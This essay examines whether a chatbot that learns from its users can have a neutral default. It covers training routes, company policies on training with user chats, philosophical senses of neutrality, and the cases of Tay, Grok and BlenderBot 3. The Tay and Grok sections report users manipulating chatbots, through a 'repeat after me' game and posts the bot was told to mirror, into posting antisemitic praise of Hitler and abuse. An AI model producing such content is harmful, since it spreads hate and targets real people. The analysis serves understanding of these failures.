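# Can an AI system that learns from its users have a neutral default?

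## What neutrality can mean, and how users shape a model

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs with billions of internal numbers called weights. Developers adjust the weights until the model predicts text well, and the model uses them to produce every reply. Much of the training text comes from the web and licensed collections, and some comes from users. Users also rate the chatbot's answers and leave facts about themselves in its memory.

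Users therefore influence how a model answers other people, and they disagree with one another about abortion, taxes, religion and much else. A developer has to decide what the model does on such subjects when nobody has given it instructions. One attractive idea is to have the model take its values from everyone who talks to it, since it then seems that the company has imposed nothing and the default favours nobody. Whether this works depends partly on how users' words reach the model and partly on what "neutral" means, because the word covers several standards that can conflict.

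### Four routes from users to a model

OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* describes data preparation, pre-training, post-training, and improvement after release. In pre-training, the developer fits the model's weights to a very large body of text. In post-training, it adjusts them on a smaller set of example answers and scores, so that the model answers questions instead of just continuing text. Users influence the model's behavior mainly at the later stages, sometimes without any training.

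Copying is the simplest way for users to shape a model. The system stores what people type and reuses it, whole or in pieces, in replies to other people. The developer decides to allow this and chooses which words to block, but users supply the material. Each message counts equally, so a person who sends a thousand has a thousand times the influence of a person who sends one, and a small group that agrees on a text can outweigh a larger public that never coordinated. The big chatbots do not generally work this way, because their weights stay fixed between training runs. However, live search can have a similar effect. xAI (2025), the developer of the chatbot Grok, describes a feature that searches public posts on the social network X while Grok is composing an answer. Something a user posts in the morning can appear in a stranger's answer that afternoon, and the search ranking determines how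 much influence each post has.

Retraining on stored chats is slower, but it changes the model's weights for everyone. The company saves conversations, picks some, cleans them and trains the model further on them, so it makes most of the choices. Microsoft argues in the FAQ for its Copilot chatbot that more diverse conversations help its models serve regional languages and cultural references. According to the same FAQ, which mentions local privacy laws, Microsoft excludes all users in Brazil, mainland China, Israel, Nigeria, South Korea and Vietnam from training. There may be good legal reasons for every exclusion, but together they still limit whose conversations the model learns from.

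Sometimes other users choose whether a person's messages can be used for training. *Privacy Matters* (Clark, 2023), written on Meta's behalf, says the company does not train on private messages between friends unless someone in the chat shares them with its AI features.

How much each conversation counts in training is harder to find out, because the large companies' consumer terms do not give the weighting. A plain training run weights all text equally, so people who write more have more influence. A developer can also cap heavy users, repeat conversations it likes or discard ones it doesn't. Sometimes the model learns from a user's question paired with a reviewer's answer instead of the original reply. Under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, human reviewers read a subset of conversations, mark replies as low-quality, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest better ones, which Google then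 uses to improve its models.

Ratings work differently again. User feedback means the signals people give about a model's answers: a thumbs up, a thumbs down, a choice between two replies side by side. No company could collect a rating for every reply its model might produce, so developers train a second program to predict the ratings. This is the reward model. Stray (2025), in *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI*, describes it in a line, as a model that learns to predict which of two outputs a human rater would prefer. In the usual method it gives each reply a score r, and the scores stand for probabilities:

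P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developer adjusts the reward model until these probabilities match the raters' choices, and then trains the chatbot to produce replies with higher scores. If 73 in 100 raters prefer reply A, the formula scores A about one point higher than the other reply. Training then pushes the chatbot towards A for every user, including those who would have agreed with the other 27 raters.

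The raters may be people whom the developer hires and instructs, or they may be users. Users who rate answers select themselves, and those who never click contribute no ratings. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a ChatGPT user who has opted out of training may still release an entire conversation for training by clicking thumbs up or thumbs down. Google collects up to the last 24 hours of a person's chats along with their feedback, even if they have switched training off, and xAI reserves the right to train on feedback from people who have opted out. So the most privacy-minded users are left out of the ordinary training data but can enter it when an answer pleases or annoys them enough to click.

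Context and memory don't change the model's weights. Within a conversation, the software sends the model the earlier messages along with each new one, so they affect the next reply. With memory, the system also saves notes about a user and adds them to later chats. Each user influences only their own replies this way. The developer still decides what personalisation can draw on. Microsoft has Copilot remember a person's name, interests and goals, but says it never tailors replies to health, race or political affiliation. xAI lets people personalise Grok with their activity on X, which for many users will include a lot of politics.

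Companies usually give users separate controls for memory and training. OpenAI has a setting for each, and a Copilot user can opt out of training and keep personalisation. When both are on, replies that memory has already tailored to one person are included in the chats used to train the next model.

### Who trains on chats, and on what terms

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) is the most complete comparison of company policies. It examines 28 documents from six American developers, mostly as they stood in May 2025, and concludes that all six appear to train on consumer chats by default. For five of them, the evidence is the companies' written policies. Amazon's policies did not mention the subject, so the researchers relied on a notice inside its Nova chatbot.

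Anthropic, which makes Claude, was the exception until 2025, training on a chat only if the user had switched training on. Wheeler (2025), in *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, reported that Anthropic reversed this in August and now trains on chats unless the user switches training off. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) presents the same change as giving users a choice, and Anthropic did ask them directly. New users were asked at sign-up, and existing users had to answer by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. Anthropic keeps chats it may train on for up to five years and other chats for 30 days.

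The pattern has held since. In September 2026, *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (Barrett, 2026) found that most major chatbots train on consumer conversations by default. In April 2026 GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting service, began training on what individual subscribers type into its coding assistant unless they opt out, according to The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models*. GitHub had first tried this with data from Microsoft's own employees, and programmers then accepted more of the assistant's suggestions. Google extended the practice beyond chatbots in July, announcing that it would train by default on photos and other material that people upload through Search, according to Axios' *What happens to the secrets you share with AI* (2026). *Scope and opt-out of model training on Gemini personal account chats* (2026) confirmed from Google's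 help pages that Keep Activity, the setting that controls training for Gemini, was still on by default for adults with personal accounts on 8 November 2026.

Meta announced in 2025 that it would train on Europeans' conversations with its assistant and on adults' public posts. Its stated aim in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) is for its models to reflect European cultures, languages and history. Meta also says there that Europeans can object to the use of their public data.

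| Company and product | How a consumer can stay out | What the company leaves out anyway |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, ChatGPT | Opt-out for new conversations; temporary chats | Business and API customers, unless they opt in |
| Google, Gemini | Switching off Keep Activity; temporary chats | Audio and live video, unless the user agrees |
| Anthropic, Claude | A training setting; deleting a chat keeps it out of future training | Commercial, government, education and API customers |
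| Microsoft, Copilot | Opt-out for past and future conversations | Under-18s, signed-out users, organisational accounts, six countries |
| Meta, Meta AI | No clear route, as King and colleagues read the policies | Private messages that nobody shares with the AI |
| xAI, Grok | A setting or private chat; in some regions outside the EU and UK, no opt-out for signed-out users | Business and enterprise customers |

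King and colleagues call this a two-tiered system because business customers get privacy by default, while consumers have to ask for it. This matters for neutrality because the users these models learn from are mostly private individuals who have left a setting alone. What a hospital, a law firm or a ministry types through its business account stays out, and so do the chats of people who distrust the company enough to find the setting and turn it off. Users who opt out can also lose features, since some of the apps that Gemini connects to stop working when Keep Activity is off.

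### Three senses of neutrality

Two neighbours share a wall. One practises the trumpet in the evenings and the other goes to bed early. They ask a mediator for a rule, and the mediator proposes that neither flat may have music after nine.

Neutrality of treatment means applying the same rule to every person or viewpoint, whatever the result. The proposal has this, since both flats are under the same ban. But it lacks neutrality of effect, which means leaving no person or viewpoint better or worse off than the others. Only one neighbour owns a trumpet, so the ban restricts only that neighbour. To even out the effect, the mediator would have to ask different things of each. For example, one could play the trumpet on three evenings a week, and the other could sleep with earplugs on those nights.

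Neutrality of justification means defending a rule only with reasons that do not assume one contested view of the good is right. The mediator could defend the same ban with either of two reasons. The trumpeter can accept, perhaps grudgingly, that the wall is thin and both neighbours have work in the morning, but has no cause to accept that a quiet life is better than a musical one.

People who argue about whether a chatbot is neutral are often using different senses. Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, which could be a demand about treatment or about effect. A developer that retrains on all consumer chats under one rule treats its users alike. The effect is still lopsided, because talkative users leave more text. (Voting theorists also have a technical property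 with the name neutrality, which concerns the labels on the options in a vote.)

Some senses of neutrality are easier for an outsider to check than others. Treatment is the easiest, since anyone can make the same request from two political sides and compare the replies. Consequences and intentions are harder to test because, as Fisher and colleagues point out, consequences are uncertain and nobody can fully know a decision-maker's intentions. Justification avoids part of the problem with intentions. A company can publish its reasons, and readers can consider whether people on the losing side could accept them, without knowing what anyone intended.

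Defining neutrality by effect has a further problem when the effect is on opinion, because a chatbot trained to leave everybody's views unchanged would work to stop people changing their minds. Stray describes how such a chatbot could be built. People would talk politics with a model, and developers would measure how far their voting intentions moved and keep adjusting the model until the movement was zero. The resulting model would argue against a user who was coming round to a new view, hide the information that was persuading them, or lie. Its training would penalise any shift in opinion, whether it came from a good argument or from manipulation. Stray looks instead to professional mediators, some of whom describe themselves as "multi-partial", meaning that they favour every party equally rather than favouring none, as an impartial mediator would.

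Political philosophers worked out most of these distinctions with the state in mind. Ronald Dworkin argued in the 1970s that a government treats its citizens as equals only if its decisions do not rest on one view of what makes a life good. Because citizens disagree about this, a government that prefers one view in a sense prefers the people who hold it. In a 1993 passage that Fisher and colleagues quote, John Rawls considered a state that does nothing intended to promote one comprehensive doctrine, or whole outlook on life and morals, over another. He did not ask that the state's actions affect all doctrines equally, which he thought impracticable because any set of institutions makes some ways of life easier to keep up than others.

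Fisher and colleagues hold that such principles apply to AI developers too. This needs some defence, because a state can imprison people and is hard to leave, whereas a chatbot's user can stop using it. But King and colleagues cite estimates that the six companies they study hold nearly 90% of the American chatbot market, with ChatGPT alone above half, so a slant in one company's product reaches many people at once. That reach seems enough reason to expect some kind of neutrality from a large developer, though less clearly enough to expect everything that liberals ask of a state.

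Joseph Raz rejected the view that the state must be neutral between ways of life, but he wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". For example, a ban on music from seven o'clock is less neutral in its effects than a ban from nine. Fisher and colleagues build on this, arguing that complete political neutrality in AI is impossible but that developers can still get closer to it or further from it. However, a change can make a rule more neutral in one sense and less neutral in another, as the earplugs did.

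### Defaults, and the effects of doing nothing

A default is what a system does when no user, customer or developer has told it to do otherwise. A customer here is a business that builds its own product on the model and can give it standing instructions. Defaults include settings, such as Keep Activity, and behaviour, such as how long answers are, whether the model gives an opinion on gun control when asked, and which side's arguments come first.

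Anthropic's change in 2025 shows how much a default can matter even when the options stay the same. Claude users could allow or refuse training both before and after the change, but Anthropic now treated those who never touched the setting differently.

Having a model do less does not necessarily keep a developer from taking sides. If the mediator goes home without proposing anything, the trumpet playing continues, which favours the neighbour who plays. Fisher and colleagues claim that taking no position implicitly favours the stronger side, and their chatbot examples are more persuasive than the general claim. A model that refuses political questions may keep members of a minority from learning what their rights are. If a user asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the model only reports that the current share is 30%, it can seem to endorse 30%. If a model refuses one side's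 requests more often than the other's, the refusals are themselves a bias.

Silence is still not as partisan as advocacy. A refusal usually sways fewer people than an argument does, and Raz's point about degree applies here too. But silence, like any other default, has effects that somebody has to defend.

### Three fields that have argued about neutrality before

Researchers in science and technology studies (STS) examine how people make scientific knowledge and technology, and what social choices the results contain. They ask whether a tool is neutral until someone uses it, or whether its design already suits some people better than others, whether or not the designer intended it. They have also had to ask whether they themselves can describe a scientific dispute even-handedly without helping one side.

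Common-carrier law requires businesses that offer to carry goods or messages for the public to serve all comers without unreasonable discrimination. Lawyers argue over which businesses the duty covers and what counts as a fair reason for refusing a customer. The neutrality involved is mostly neutrality of treatment, so a telephone company doesn't need to know whom a call will help. The comparison with chatbots is awkward in one respect, because a chatbot composes its own words instead of transmitting the user's.

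Platform governance concerns the rules for what online services that host, rank or recommend users' posts remove, what they show first and how users can appeal. Researchers and courts ask whether a feed based on users' clicks expresses the users' choices or the company's. They also ask about viewpoint discrimination, which is treating speech worse because of the opinion it expresses, and about rules that mention no opinion but still burden one side more.

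The question is whether any rule can give an AI system that learns from its users a default that favours nobody, and in which of the three senses. Companies, judges, officials and researchers have tried or proposed a range of rules: learn from everyone alike, reward what users like, count all preferences equally, carry every message, reflect what users type, follow what users do, present both sides, obey an official definition, or look for the answer that opposing sides approve of equally. Several have already been used on the public at full scale, some long before chatbots, and there are records of who gained and lost.

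## Robert Moses's low bridges and the claim that no technology is neutral

A developer might hope to avoid choosing among these rules by building in no values. The chatbot would be a tool, and any values in its answers would belong to its users. Philosophers and STS researchers have argued for more than forty years about whether a tool can be free of values, and much of the debate has been about some road bridges near New York.

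### The bridges and Winner's two claims

Robert Moses (1888–1981) built highways, parks and bridges in and around New York for about half a century. He never won an election but had more power than most elected officials. His works include Long Island's parkways, which are landscaped roads for cars, and Jones Beach State Park, which opened in 1929. In *Do Artifacts Have Politics?* (1980), the political theorist Langdon Winner pointed out that many of the parkway bridges are low, some with only nine feet of clearance at the kerb, when a bus was about twelve feet tall. According to Winner, Moses chose the height to keep buses off the parkways, and so to keep people who relied on buses, many of them poor or black, away from the beach.

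Winner's essay makes two claims that readers often treat as one. The first is that the design of a device can settle a dispute in a community. If the story about Moses is true, his bridges settled a political question, who should share the beach, without a vote. Winner did not think anyone had to intend such a result. He wrote that in cases like that of the mechanical tomato harvester, "the technological deck has been stacked long in advance". Researchers at the University of California developed the harvester to save labour, and Winner does not accuse them of plotting against small farms. But the machine cost more than $50,000 and paid for itself only on large farms, and the number of tomato growers in California fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973.

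The other claim is that some technologies require certain political arrangements, or at least fit them much better than the alternatives. An atomic bomb needs a strict chain of command. Solar panels suit local control, although a central utility can own them too. A chatbot that serves everyone from one set of weights is probably like solar panels, in that it suits some arrangements without requiring them. Somebody has to decide, once for all users, how much their messages count. A large company is well placed to do that, but a public body or a cooperative could also do it.

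### Did Moses do it?

Winner took the story from Robert Caro's 1974 biography of Moses, *The Power Broker*. In *Do Politics Have Artefacts?* (1999), the sociologist Bernward Joerges traced Caro's evidence to two interviews. Sidney Shapiro, an engineer on Moses's staff, told Caro about the instruction to build the bridges too low for buses. Lee Koppelman, a regional planner, had noticed the low bridges and measured eleven feet at the kerb instead of the fourteen he expected. Koppelman inferred Moses's motive from the bridges' height, so only Shapiro's account is direct evidence of what Moses wanted.

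Joerges also doubted that the bridges kept anyone out. American parkways routinely excluded trucks, buses and other commercial vehicles, a practice that went back to the carriage drives of nineteenth-century parks. The one exception Joerges found was the road from Washington to Mount Vernon, where the bus lobby won access after a long fight. Buses therefore could not have used the Long Island parkways, however high the bridges were. Ordinary roads ran alongside and across the parkways, and a railway had served the island since 1877. Higher bridges would also have cost much more. But Moses had vetoed a railway branch to Jones Beach, and Joerges called him a "structural racist", meaning that his policies left the existing relations of race and class as they were.

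In *Do artefacts have ambivalence?*, published in the same issue, Steve Woolgar and Geoff Cooper (1999) printed a timetable of buses to Jones Beach. They had discussed with the editor whether to publish the timetable alone, as "the shortest definitive refutation ever published", a remark that David Berry (2015) quoted on a mailing list for historians of computing. But in the article they denied that anyone could refute the story definitively, called it an urban legend, and said nobody had established Moses's true intentions. Joerges (1999) objected in a reply, *Scams Cannot be Busted*, that Moses's intentions had played no significant part in the original criticism, which was mainly a warning about teaching with parables.

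The timetable shows only that buses now go to the beach. They may take other roads, and a modern timetable is poor evidence about the 1930s. Thomas Haigh, a historian in the same mailing-list exchange as Berry, guessed that Caro's claim had been true at first and that buses had since become lower.

Historians still disagree. History News Network's *Fact Check*, an excerpt from a 2021 Washington Post article, reports that Kenneth Jackson of Columbia University says Caro is wrong. Jackson's source is Arnold Vollmer, the landscape architect in charge of the bridges' design, who attributed their height to cost. Thomas Campanella, a historian of city planning at Cornell, had also doubted the story before he took measurements. He compared the heights of the 20 original bridges and overpasses on Moses's Southern State Parkway with those of 20 on other parkways of the period, found that Moses's were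 substantially lower, and concluded that Shapiro appeared to be right.

Campanella's measurements are evidence against Joerges's claim that Moses did nothing different from other parks commissioners. They do not establish his motive, because an unusually tight budget would also produce unusually low bridges. Shapiro's testimony and the measurements together make intent plausible. The evidence that the bridges themselves kept many people from the beach is weaker, since the ban on buses would have kept most of those people away anyway.

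### What is left if the story is wrong

Omer Ein Habar (2023), in *Path Dependence*, describes the bridges as a physical constraint that enforces the legal ban on buses. In April 2018 a coach full of students drove onto a Long Island parkway and hit a low overpass, injuring dozens. Even if New York lifted the ban, tall buses could not use the road until somebody rebuilt the bridges, whether Moses built them low out of prejudice, to save money or because he liked how they looked.

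Joerges concluded instead that power lies in the rights people hold over a built space, and that the shape of the space limits people only rarely and trivially. The coach accident is hard to reconcile with that, although Joerges is right that for decades the rule did more than the low bridges to keep buses out.

In the preface to a new edition of *The whale and the reactor*, which reprints the essay, Winner (2020) keeps the story but moves the bridges to the Long Island Expressway, a highway for general traffic that Moses built alongside the parkways. Winner adds that readers can look for political artefacts elsewhere, whatever they think of the bridges. This defence is reasonable, because the original essay gives the bridges only three paragraphs, and the tomato harvester supports the essay's first claim without any theory of motive. Someone who rejects the story loses the most famous example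 of deliberate exclusion by design, but whether a technology is neutral in its effects does not depend on motives, since a well-meaning developer can still release a chatbot that serves some people worse than others.

### The case for neutral tools

The philosopher Joseph Pitt has defended the opposite view, that artefacts contain no values and only people's uses of them are good or bad. A 2014 paper by Pitt takes its title from the slogan "guns don't kill, people kill". Boaz Miller, in *Is Technology Value-Neutral?* (2021), reconstructs Pitt's argument to attack it. In Miller's reconstruction, Pitt argues that if an artefact holds values in any interesting sense, people must be able to find them in it by observation. Since people cannot, the values are either absent or present only in a trivial sense.

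Pitt imagines looking at a drawing of one of Moses's overpasses and asking somebody to point to the value. They might point to the height, but that is a number, like the depth of the roadbed, and Pitt asks why only the height should count as racist. People also read different things into the same object. A football stadium may mean prestige to a university president and a step towards a career to a player, so it is unclear whose values it holds. Pitt grants that engineers weigh costs against safety when they choose, say, a cheaper way to cast a concrete ceiling, but he doesn't think this is special to technology, because all human decisions involve such weighing.

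Miller first replies that values can be present without anyone noticing them. Miller's example is a blind admirer of archery who cannot recognise excellence in an archer. This doesn't quite answer Pitt, because other people can see the archer shoot. Miller's second reply is better. Observers can identify values by asking what a feature is for. Bars across a city bench, for example, stop homeless people from lying down. Miller proposes that an artefact embodies a value if its function is value-laden, it needs certain physical features to perform that function well, and those features have no other reasonable justification.

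Miller accepts Winner's history for the sake of argument. But if cost or scenery explains the bridges' height, they fail Miller's test, because the low clearance has another justification. That would not make them neutral, since the test gives a sufficient condition for not being neutral, not a necessary one. Still, most features of most designs have some innocent justification, so only flagrant cases will pass the test.

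Miller answers the charge of triviality by pointing to how long artefacts last. American attitudes to race have changed enormously since the 1920s, but the bridges are still as low as they were. The New York subway has few lifts. Its builders could have made it accessible to disabled people at the start, but doing so now would mean digging up much of it. When people change their minds, a decision built into a structure is harder to revise than an ordinary one, so it goes on constraining people who would never have agreed to it.

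### A tool that its users change

Pitt's division between a tool and its use is most convincing for tools that change little with use, such as a knife. When a company retrains a chatbot on its users' conversations, one person's use changes the chatbot that the next person gets. The next person did not choose the values that came with those conversations and usually cannot see them. So even if every value is assigned to the users, the chatbot is not neutral for a new user.

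Someone who shares Pitt's view could answer that the values still come from people and the chatbot only passes them on, much as a field shows where people have walked. This is probably the best defence of a chatbot that learns from its users. But nobody decides how a field registers footsteps, whereas a developer decides, before the first user arrives, which chats to keep, how much each one counts and what makes a reply good. The same conversations would produce a different chatbot if the developer chose differently.

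Pitt might accept all this and still say that the values lie in the developer's decisions, not in the machine. That concedes enough for the question of defaults, because the developer can then be asked to defend those decisions. *Technology* (1990), an article in a philosophy of science journal, notes that the view of technology as neutral gives control only to end users, and so leaves scientists and engineers with little moral responsibility for what they invent. The claim "we only learn from our users" similarly leaves AI developers with little responsibility for their systems.

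Miller's point about durability needs some adjustment for chatbots, which are much easier to change than bridges. Developers replace a model's weights within months and can alter its manner much faster. Values picked up from users can still matter, because the method of learning and the stored chats often outlast the models they produce, and because a chatbot's reach makes up for the short life of any one slant. A highway department can plead the expense of rebuilding two hundred overpasses, but a developer that retrains regularly lacks that excuse and has to explain why it left a known slant in place.

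Pitt's challenge to point to the value has some force against a language model, because no single weight among its billions encodes a view on immigration. But observers can test the model's behaviour with the same paired requests that check neutrality of treatment. John Danaher argued in a 2017 essay for IEET, an institute for the ethics of new technology, that technology would plainly stop being neutral if it developed preferences and acted on them, but a chatbot can fail to be neutral without having preferences of its own.

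### Three ways bias gets in

Knowing where a slant came from helps a designer. In *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum sorted the sources into three kinds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists their scheme and Winner's essay among the foundations of research on algorithmic bias. Friedman and Nissenbaum call a system biased if it discriminates systematically and unfairly against some people in favour of others. A program that refuses credit to people who regularly fail to pay their bills disadvantages them systematically, but Friedman and Nissenbaum don't call it biased because they consider the refusal reasonable.

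Pre-existing bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the system. In one of their examples, loan software deducts points from applicants for living in certain neighbourhoods. A chatbot trained on its users' messages learns what they already believe about one another. Its training also reflects who those users are, and King and colleagues' findings imply that they are largely consumers who never changed a setting. A developer can add its own prejudices when writing instructions for the people who rate replies.

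Technical bias comes from the limits of the machinery or from the way designers turn human matters into something a computer can handle. Friedman and Nissenbaum describe a database that matches organ donors with patients. Each screen fits only some of the names, so patients on the first screen have a better chance of being matched than those on later ones. Similarly, a chatbot's developer might delete near-identical messages from the training data to remove spam. The filter has no rule about opinion or religion, but it would also delete a prayer that thousands of people typed in the same words, while keeping thousands of differently worded complaints about prayer.

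Emergent bias appears only after release, when the users or the society around the system differ from what the designers assumed. The program that assigns new American doctors to hospitals dates from the early 1950s, when few women trained as doctors and few couples looked for posts together. As more women entered medicine, a procedure built for single applicants began to work against married ones, though nobody had changed it. With a chatbot, the change can take hours. In 2016, users taught Microsoft's Tay to post racist abuse within a day of its launch. The change can also be slow and hard to see. If a chatbot leans slightly one way, some of the people it irritates will stop using it, and those who remain will supply a larger share of the next training data.

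In that last case, the three kinds of bias start to reinforce one another. Friedman and Nissenbaum were mostly thinking of systems that designers finished before handing them over. When a chatbot learns from its users, a bias that emerges in one version is already in the conversations used to train the next, where it counts as pre-existing. Cleaning the data once, before launch, will not prevent this. The developer has to keep checking who is using the system, who has left and what the system has learned from them in each training run.

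So a designer cannot offer a chatbot with no values built in, and letting users shape its values does not change this, because the designer still decides how it learns from them. Some designs are still more partial than others. A bridge with fourteen feet of clearance lets through cars and buses, while one with nine feet lets through only cars. Similarly, a developer who caps the influence of heavy users reduces their advantage over other users. But a highway department cannot use Winner's argument to decide whether a quiet, scenic road is worth the loss of a bus route, and only someone who already has a view of what is unfair can apply Friedman and Nissenbaum's definition of bias. A developer needs other reasons to decide whose messages should count, and how much.

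## Tay, Grok and BlenderBot 3: learning from the public and choosing whom to learn from

The simplest answer is to let every user's messages count equally. A developer that does so can tell anyone who complains that it favours no one. Microsoft came close to trying this on 23 March 2016, when it released the chatbot Tay on Twitter (now X). The company took Tay offline about sixteen hours later because the bot had been praising Hitler.

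### What Microsoft built and what users did with it

Tay started out with a persona chosen by Microsoft, that of a young woman aged 18 to 24, the same age as the Americans it was aimed at. According to the bot's official site, quoted in Snopes' *the saga of twitter bot tay* (2016), Microsoft built it from public data and from material by a staff that included improvisational comedians. The site also said that Tay would get smarter the more people chatted with it. *Talking to Bots* (Neff and Nagy, 2016) describes how Tay told jokes, shared horoscopes and commented on selfies, and how its first reviewers found it funny, rude and ready to take sides. It gave safe, prepared answers on a few sensitive subjects, such as the death of Eric Garner at the hands of New York police in 2014.

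Before Tay had any users, Microsoft had decided how it would talk, whom it should amuse and which subjects it would avoid. Users were meant to supply much of the rest. Tay used technology from XiaoIce, a Microsoft chatbot in China. XiaoIce stores past conversations, searches them for exchanges similar to the current one and ranks the possible replies. If a chatbot like this adds new conversations to its store, it can answer one user with another user's words.

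Users found an easier way to make Tay post offensive tweets. BuzzFeed News' *How The Internet Turned Microsoft's AI Chatbot Into A Neo-Nazi* traced many of the worst ones to a game called "repeat after me". When one user tried to draw Tay into an antisemitic remark, the bot replied that it did not comment on such issues. The user then asked it to repeat the remark, and it did. Tay could also circle a face in a photograph and add a caption, so people sent it pictures of Hitler. Word spread on 4chan and 8chan, two message boards known for provocation. Tay had some filters for vulgarity, according to BuzzFeed's sources at Microsoft, but they did not stop these tweets. The bot sent more than 93,000 tweets in the short time it was online, or nearly a hundred a minute, too many for anyone to read before they went out.

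Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability. In the same statement, which the AI Incident Database reproduces, Microsoft said it had planned many filters and tested Tay with diverse groups of users. A week later, Microsoft accidentally put the bot back online and removed it again.

### How much Tay learned

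Much of the evidence about Tay concerns repetition, although people usually tell the story as one about learning. Reporters at The Verge searched more than 96,000 of Tay's tweets and concluded that many of the nastiest were copies of what users had typed. flyingpenguin's *Repeat After Me*, a blog post that quotes them, argues that Tay had a security hole and never became something different. If a bot only repeats a slur on request, that does not make it worse for the next person who talks to it.

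Users did not dictate all of Tay's offensive tweets, though. When someone asked whether the comedian Ricky Gervais was an atheist, Tay answered that Gervais had learned totalitarianism from Hitler. Tay also contradicted itself. According to a press report carried by Zeus News, within fifteen hours it called feminism a cult and also professed to love it, and it both praised and insulted the transgender celebrity Caitlyn Jenner. The Jenner replies, at least, were not phrases that anyone had asked it to repeat. One would expect such contradictions from a program that assembles replies out of other people's talk. But that talk could have come from that day's users or from the public data that Microsoft had gathered before the launch, and outsiders cannot tell which. They also do not know whether somebody designed the "repeat after me" game or the bot had picked it up.

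Tay is therefore weaker evidence than its reputation suggests about what happens when a model trains on everyone. It is better evidence about what happens when anyone can dictate what a bot says. That rule was neutral in its treatment of users, since a schoolteacher could dictate a tweet as easily as a neo-Nazi could. But the teacher gained very little, while a harasser gained a second account to post from, under Microsoft's name. Tay swore at Zoe Quinn, a game designer already being harassed by online mobs, and Quinn blamed "content neutral algorithms".

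### XiaoIce and the mirror theory

XiaoIce had about 20 million registered users in 2016, mostly on the Chinese networks Weibo and WeChat, and had held more than 10 billion conversations. BuzzFeed News noted that Microsoft's bots in China and Japan had not suffered anything like Tay's collapse. Neff and Nagy infer that the software alone cannot explain the difference, because functionally similar code produced a sociable bot in one place and a vicious one in the other.

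The comparison is suggestive but far from a controlled experiment. Neff and Nagy mention that the Chinese networks are less public than Twitter, so a user who taught XiaoIce something vile had a smaller audience. Chinese censorship matters too. In 2017 XiaoIce went offline on one Chinese service after chatbots there had given politically unwelcome answers, and it has since avoided politically sensitive terms. Even when XiaoIce avoids giving offence in China, its answers still reflect someone's judgement about what is offensive.

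Neff and Nagy also collected 1,000 tweets about Tay, each from a different user, and found two main reactions. Some people saw Tay as a victim that had only reflected society. Others saw it as a threat, a machine out of control as in science fiction. The first group assumed that technology is neutral until people corrupt it, which is close to Pitt's view of tools, and the second left people out almost entirely. Neff and Nagy reject both views and call what happened "symbiotic agency", a term they adapt from biology for cases where people act through a technology whose behaviour in turn depends on them. The trolls relied on Tay's features and followers to do what they did, and what Tay tweeted depended on the trolls' words.

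The symbiotic account fits what is known about Tay better than the mirror does. Santa Clara University's *a tale of two chatbots* points out that many of the "mirror" stories left out that a group of people had deliberately polluted the bot. People who set out to spoil a chatbot are a poor sample of society. But if designers and users produced the tweets together, as the symbiotic account holds, it is unclear who should have prevented them. Microsoft seems the best candidate, since it chose the features and the platform and was the only party that could switch the bot off.

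### Grok in July 2025

Nine years later, a much more capable chatbot failed on the same network. On 8 July 2025, Grok, which replies to users' posts on X, published antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". Its developer, then called xAI, now trades as SpaceXSI, according to SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026). xAI paused Grok's replies that evening and apologised at the end of the week. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports xAI's explanation that an update had accidentally revived some old instructions, which made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, for the 16 hours the update was live.

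xAI's account involves no retraining. Grok had users' posts in front of it when it composed a reply, and the instructions told it what to do with them. xAI tested the instructions piece by piece and blamed three, which Willison (2025) reproduces. One told Grok to work out the tone, context and language of a post and "Reflect that in your response". Another told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The third described it as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". According to xAI, Grok then went along with earlier posts in a thread when it should have refused, and reinforced whatever leanings users had brought, hate speech included.

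The instruction to match the tone of a post looks even-handed because it applies to every thread on the network, but the output depends on who is posting, whether that is gardeners discussing gardens or antisemites spreading antisemitism. xAI's explanation is plausible for that instruction. But xAI, not its users, had at some point written the instruction about offending people, which specifies whom Grok may offend. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) connects the episode with another instruction, which xAI had added the weekend before and removed on the Tuesday. It told Grok to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if they were well substantiated.

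Elon Musk, who owns the company, said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". But Engadget notes that some of the Nazi references were unprompted.

Several users pointed out that Grok had misidentified a person it was attacking, and that it seemed to be taking information from far-right troll accounts. Grok acknowledged the apparent error more than once but, CBS News reported, kept making antisemitic comments. So users supplied much of the material, and the company's instructions allowed Grok to use it.

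A few days later, Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) described a different way of choosing whom to follow. Willison had found that Grok looked up Musk's posts before answering controversial questions. This rule gives Musk influence over the answer, whereas matching the thread gives it to whoever is posting there, and users chose neither rule.

### Meta's attempt to sort helpers from trolls

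Meta had been working on the problem well before Grok's collapse. In August 2022 it opened a chatbot called BlenderBot 3 to adults in the United States, hoping to improve it with what they typed. *BlenderBot 3* (2022), its technical report, explains that Meta would train the model in large successive batches. The model did not change while people were talking to it, so researchers had time to review the conversations before training on them.

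Ju, Xu and colleagues (2022) report in *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* that crowdworkers, people paid small sums for online tasks, judged 31% of users' messages to be of poor quality. They rated 42% of those, or about 13% of all messages, rude or inappropriate. The rest were nonsensical, off topic or unresponsive to the bot. Not all of these were trolling, since people often change the subject when a chatbot bores them.

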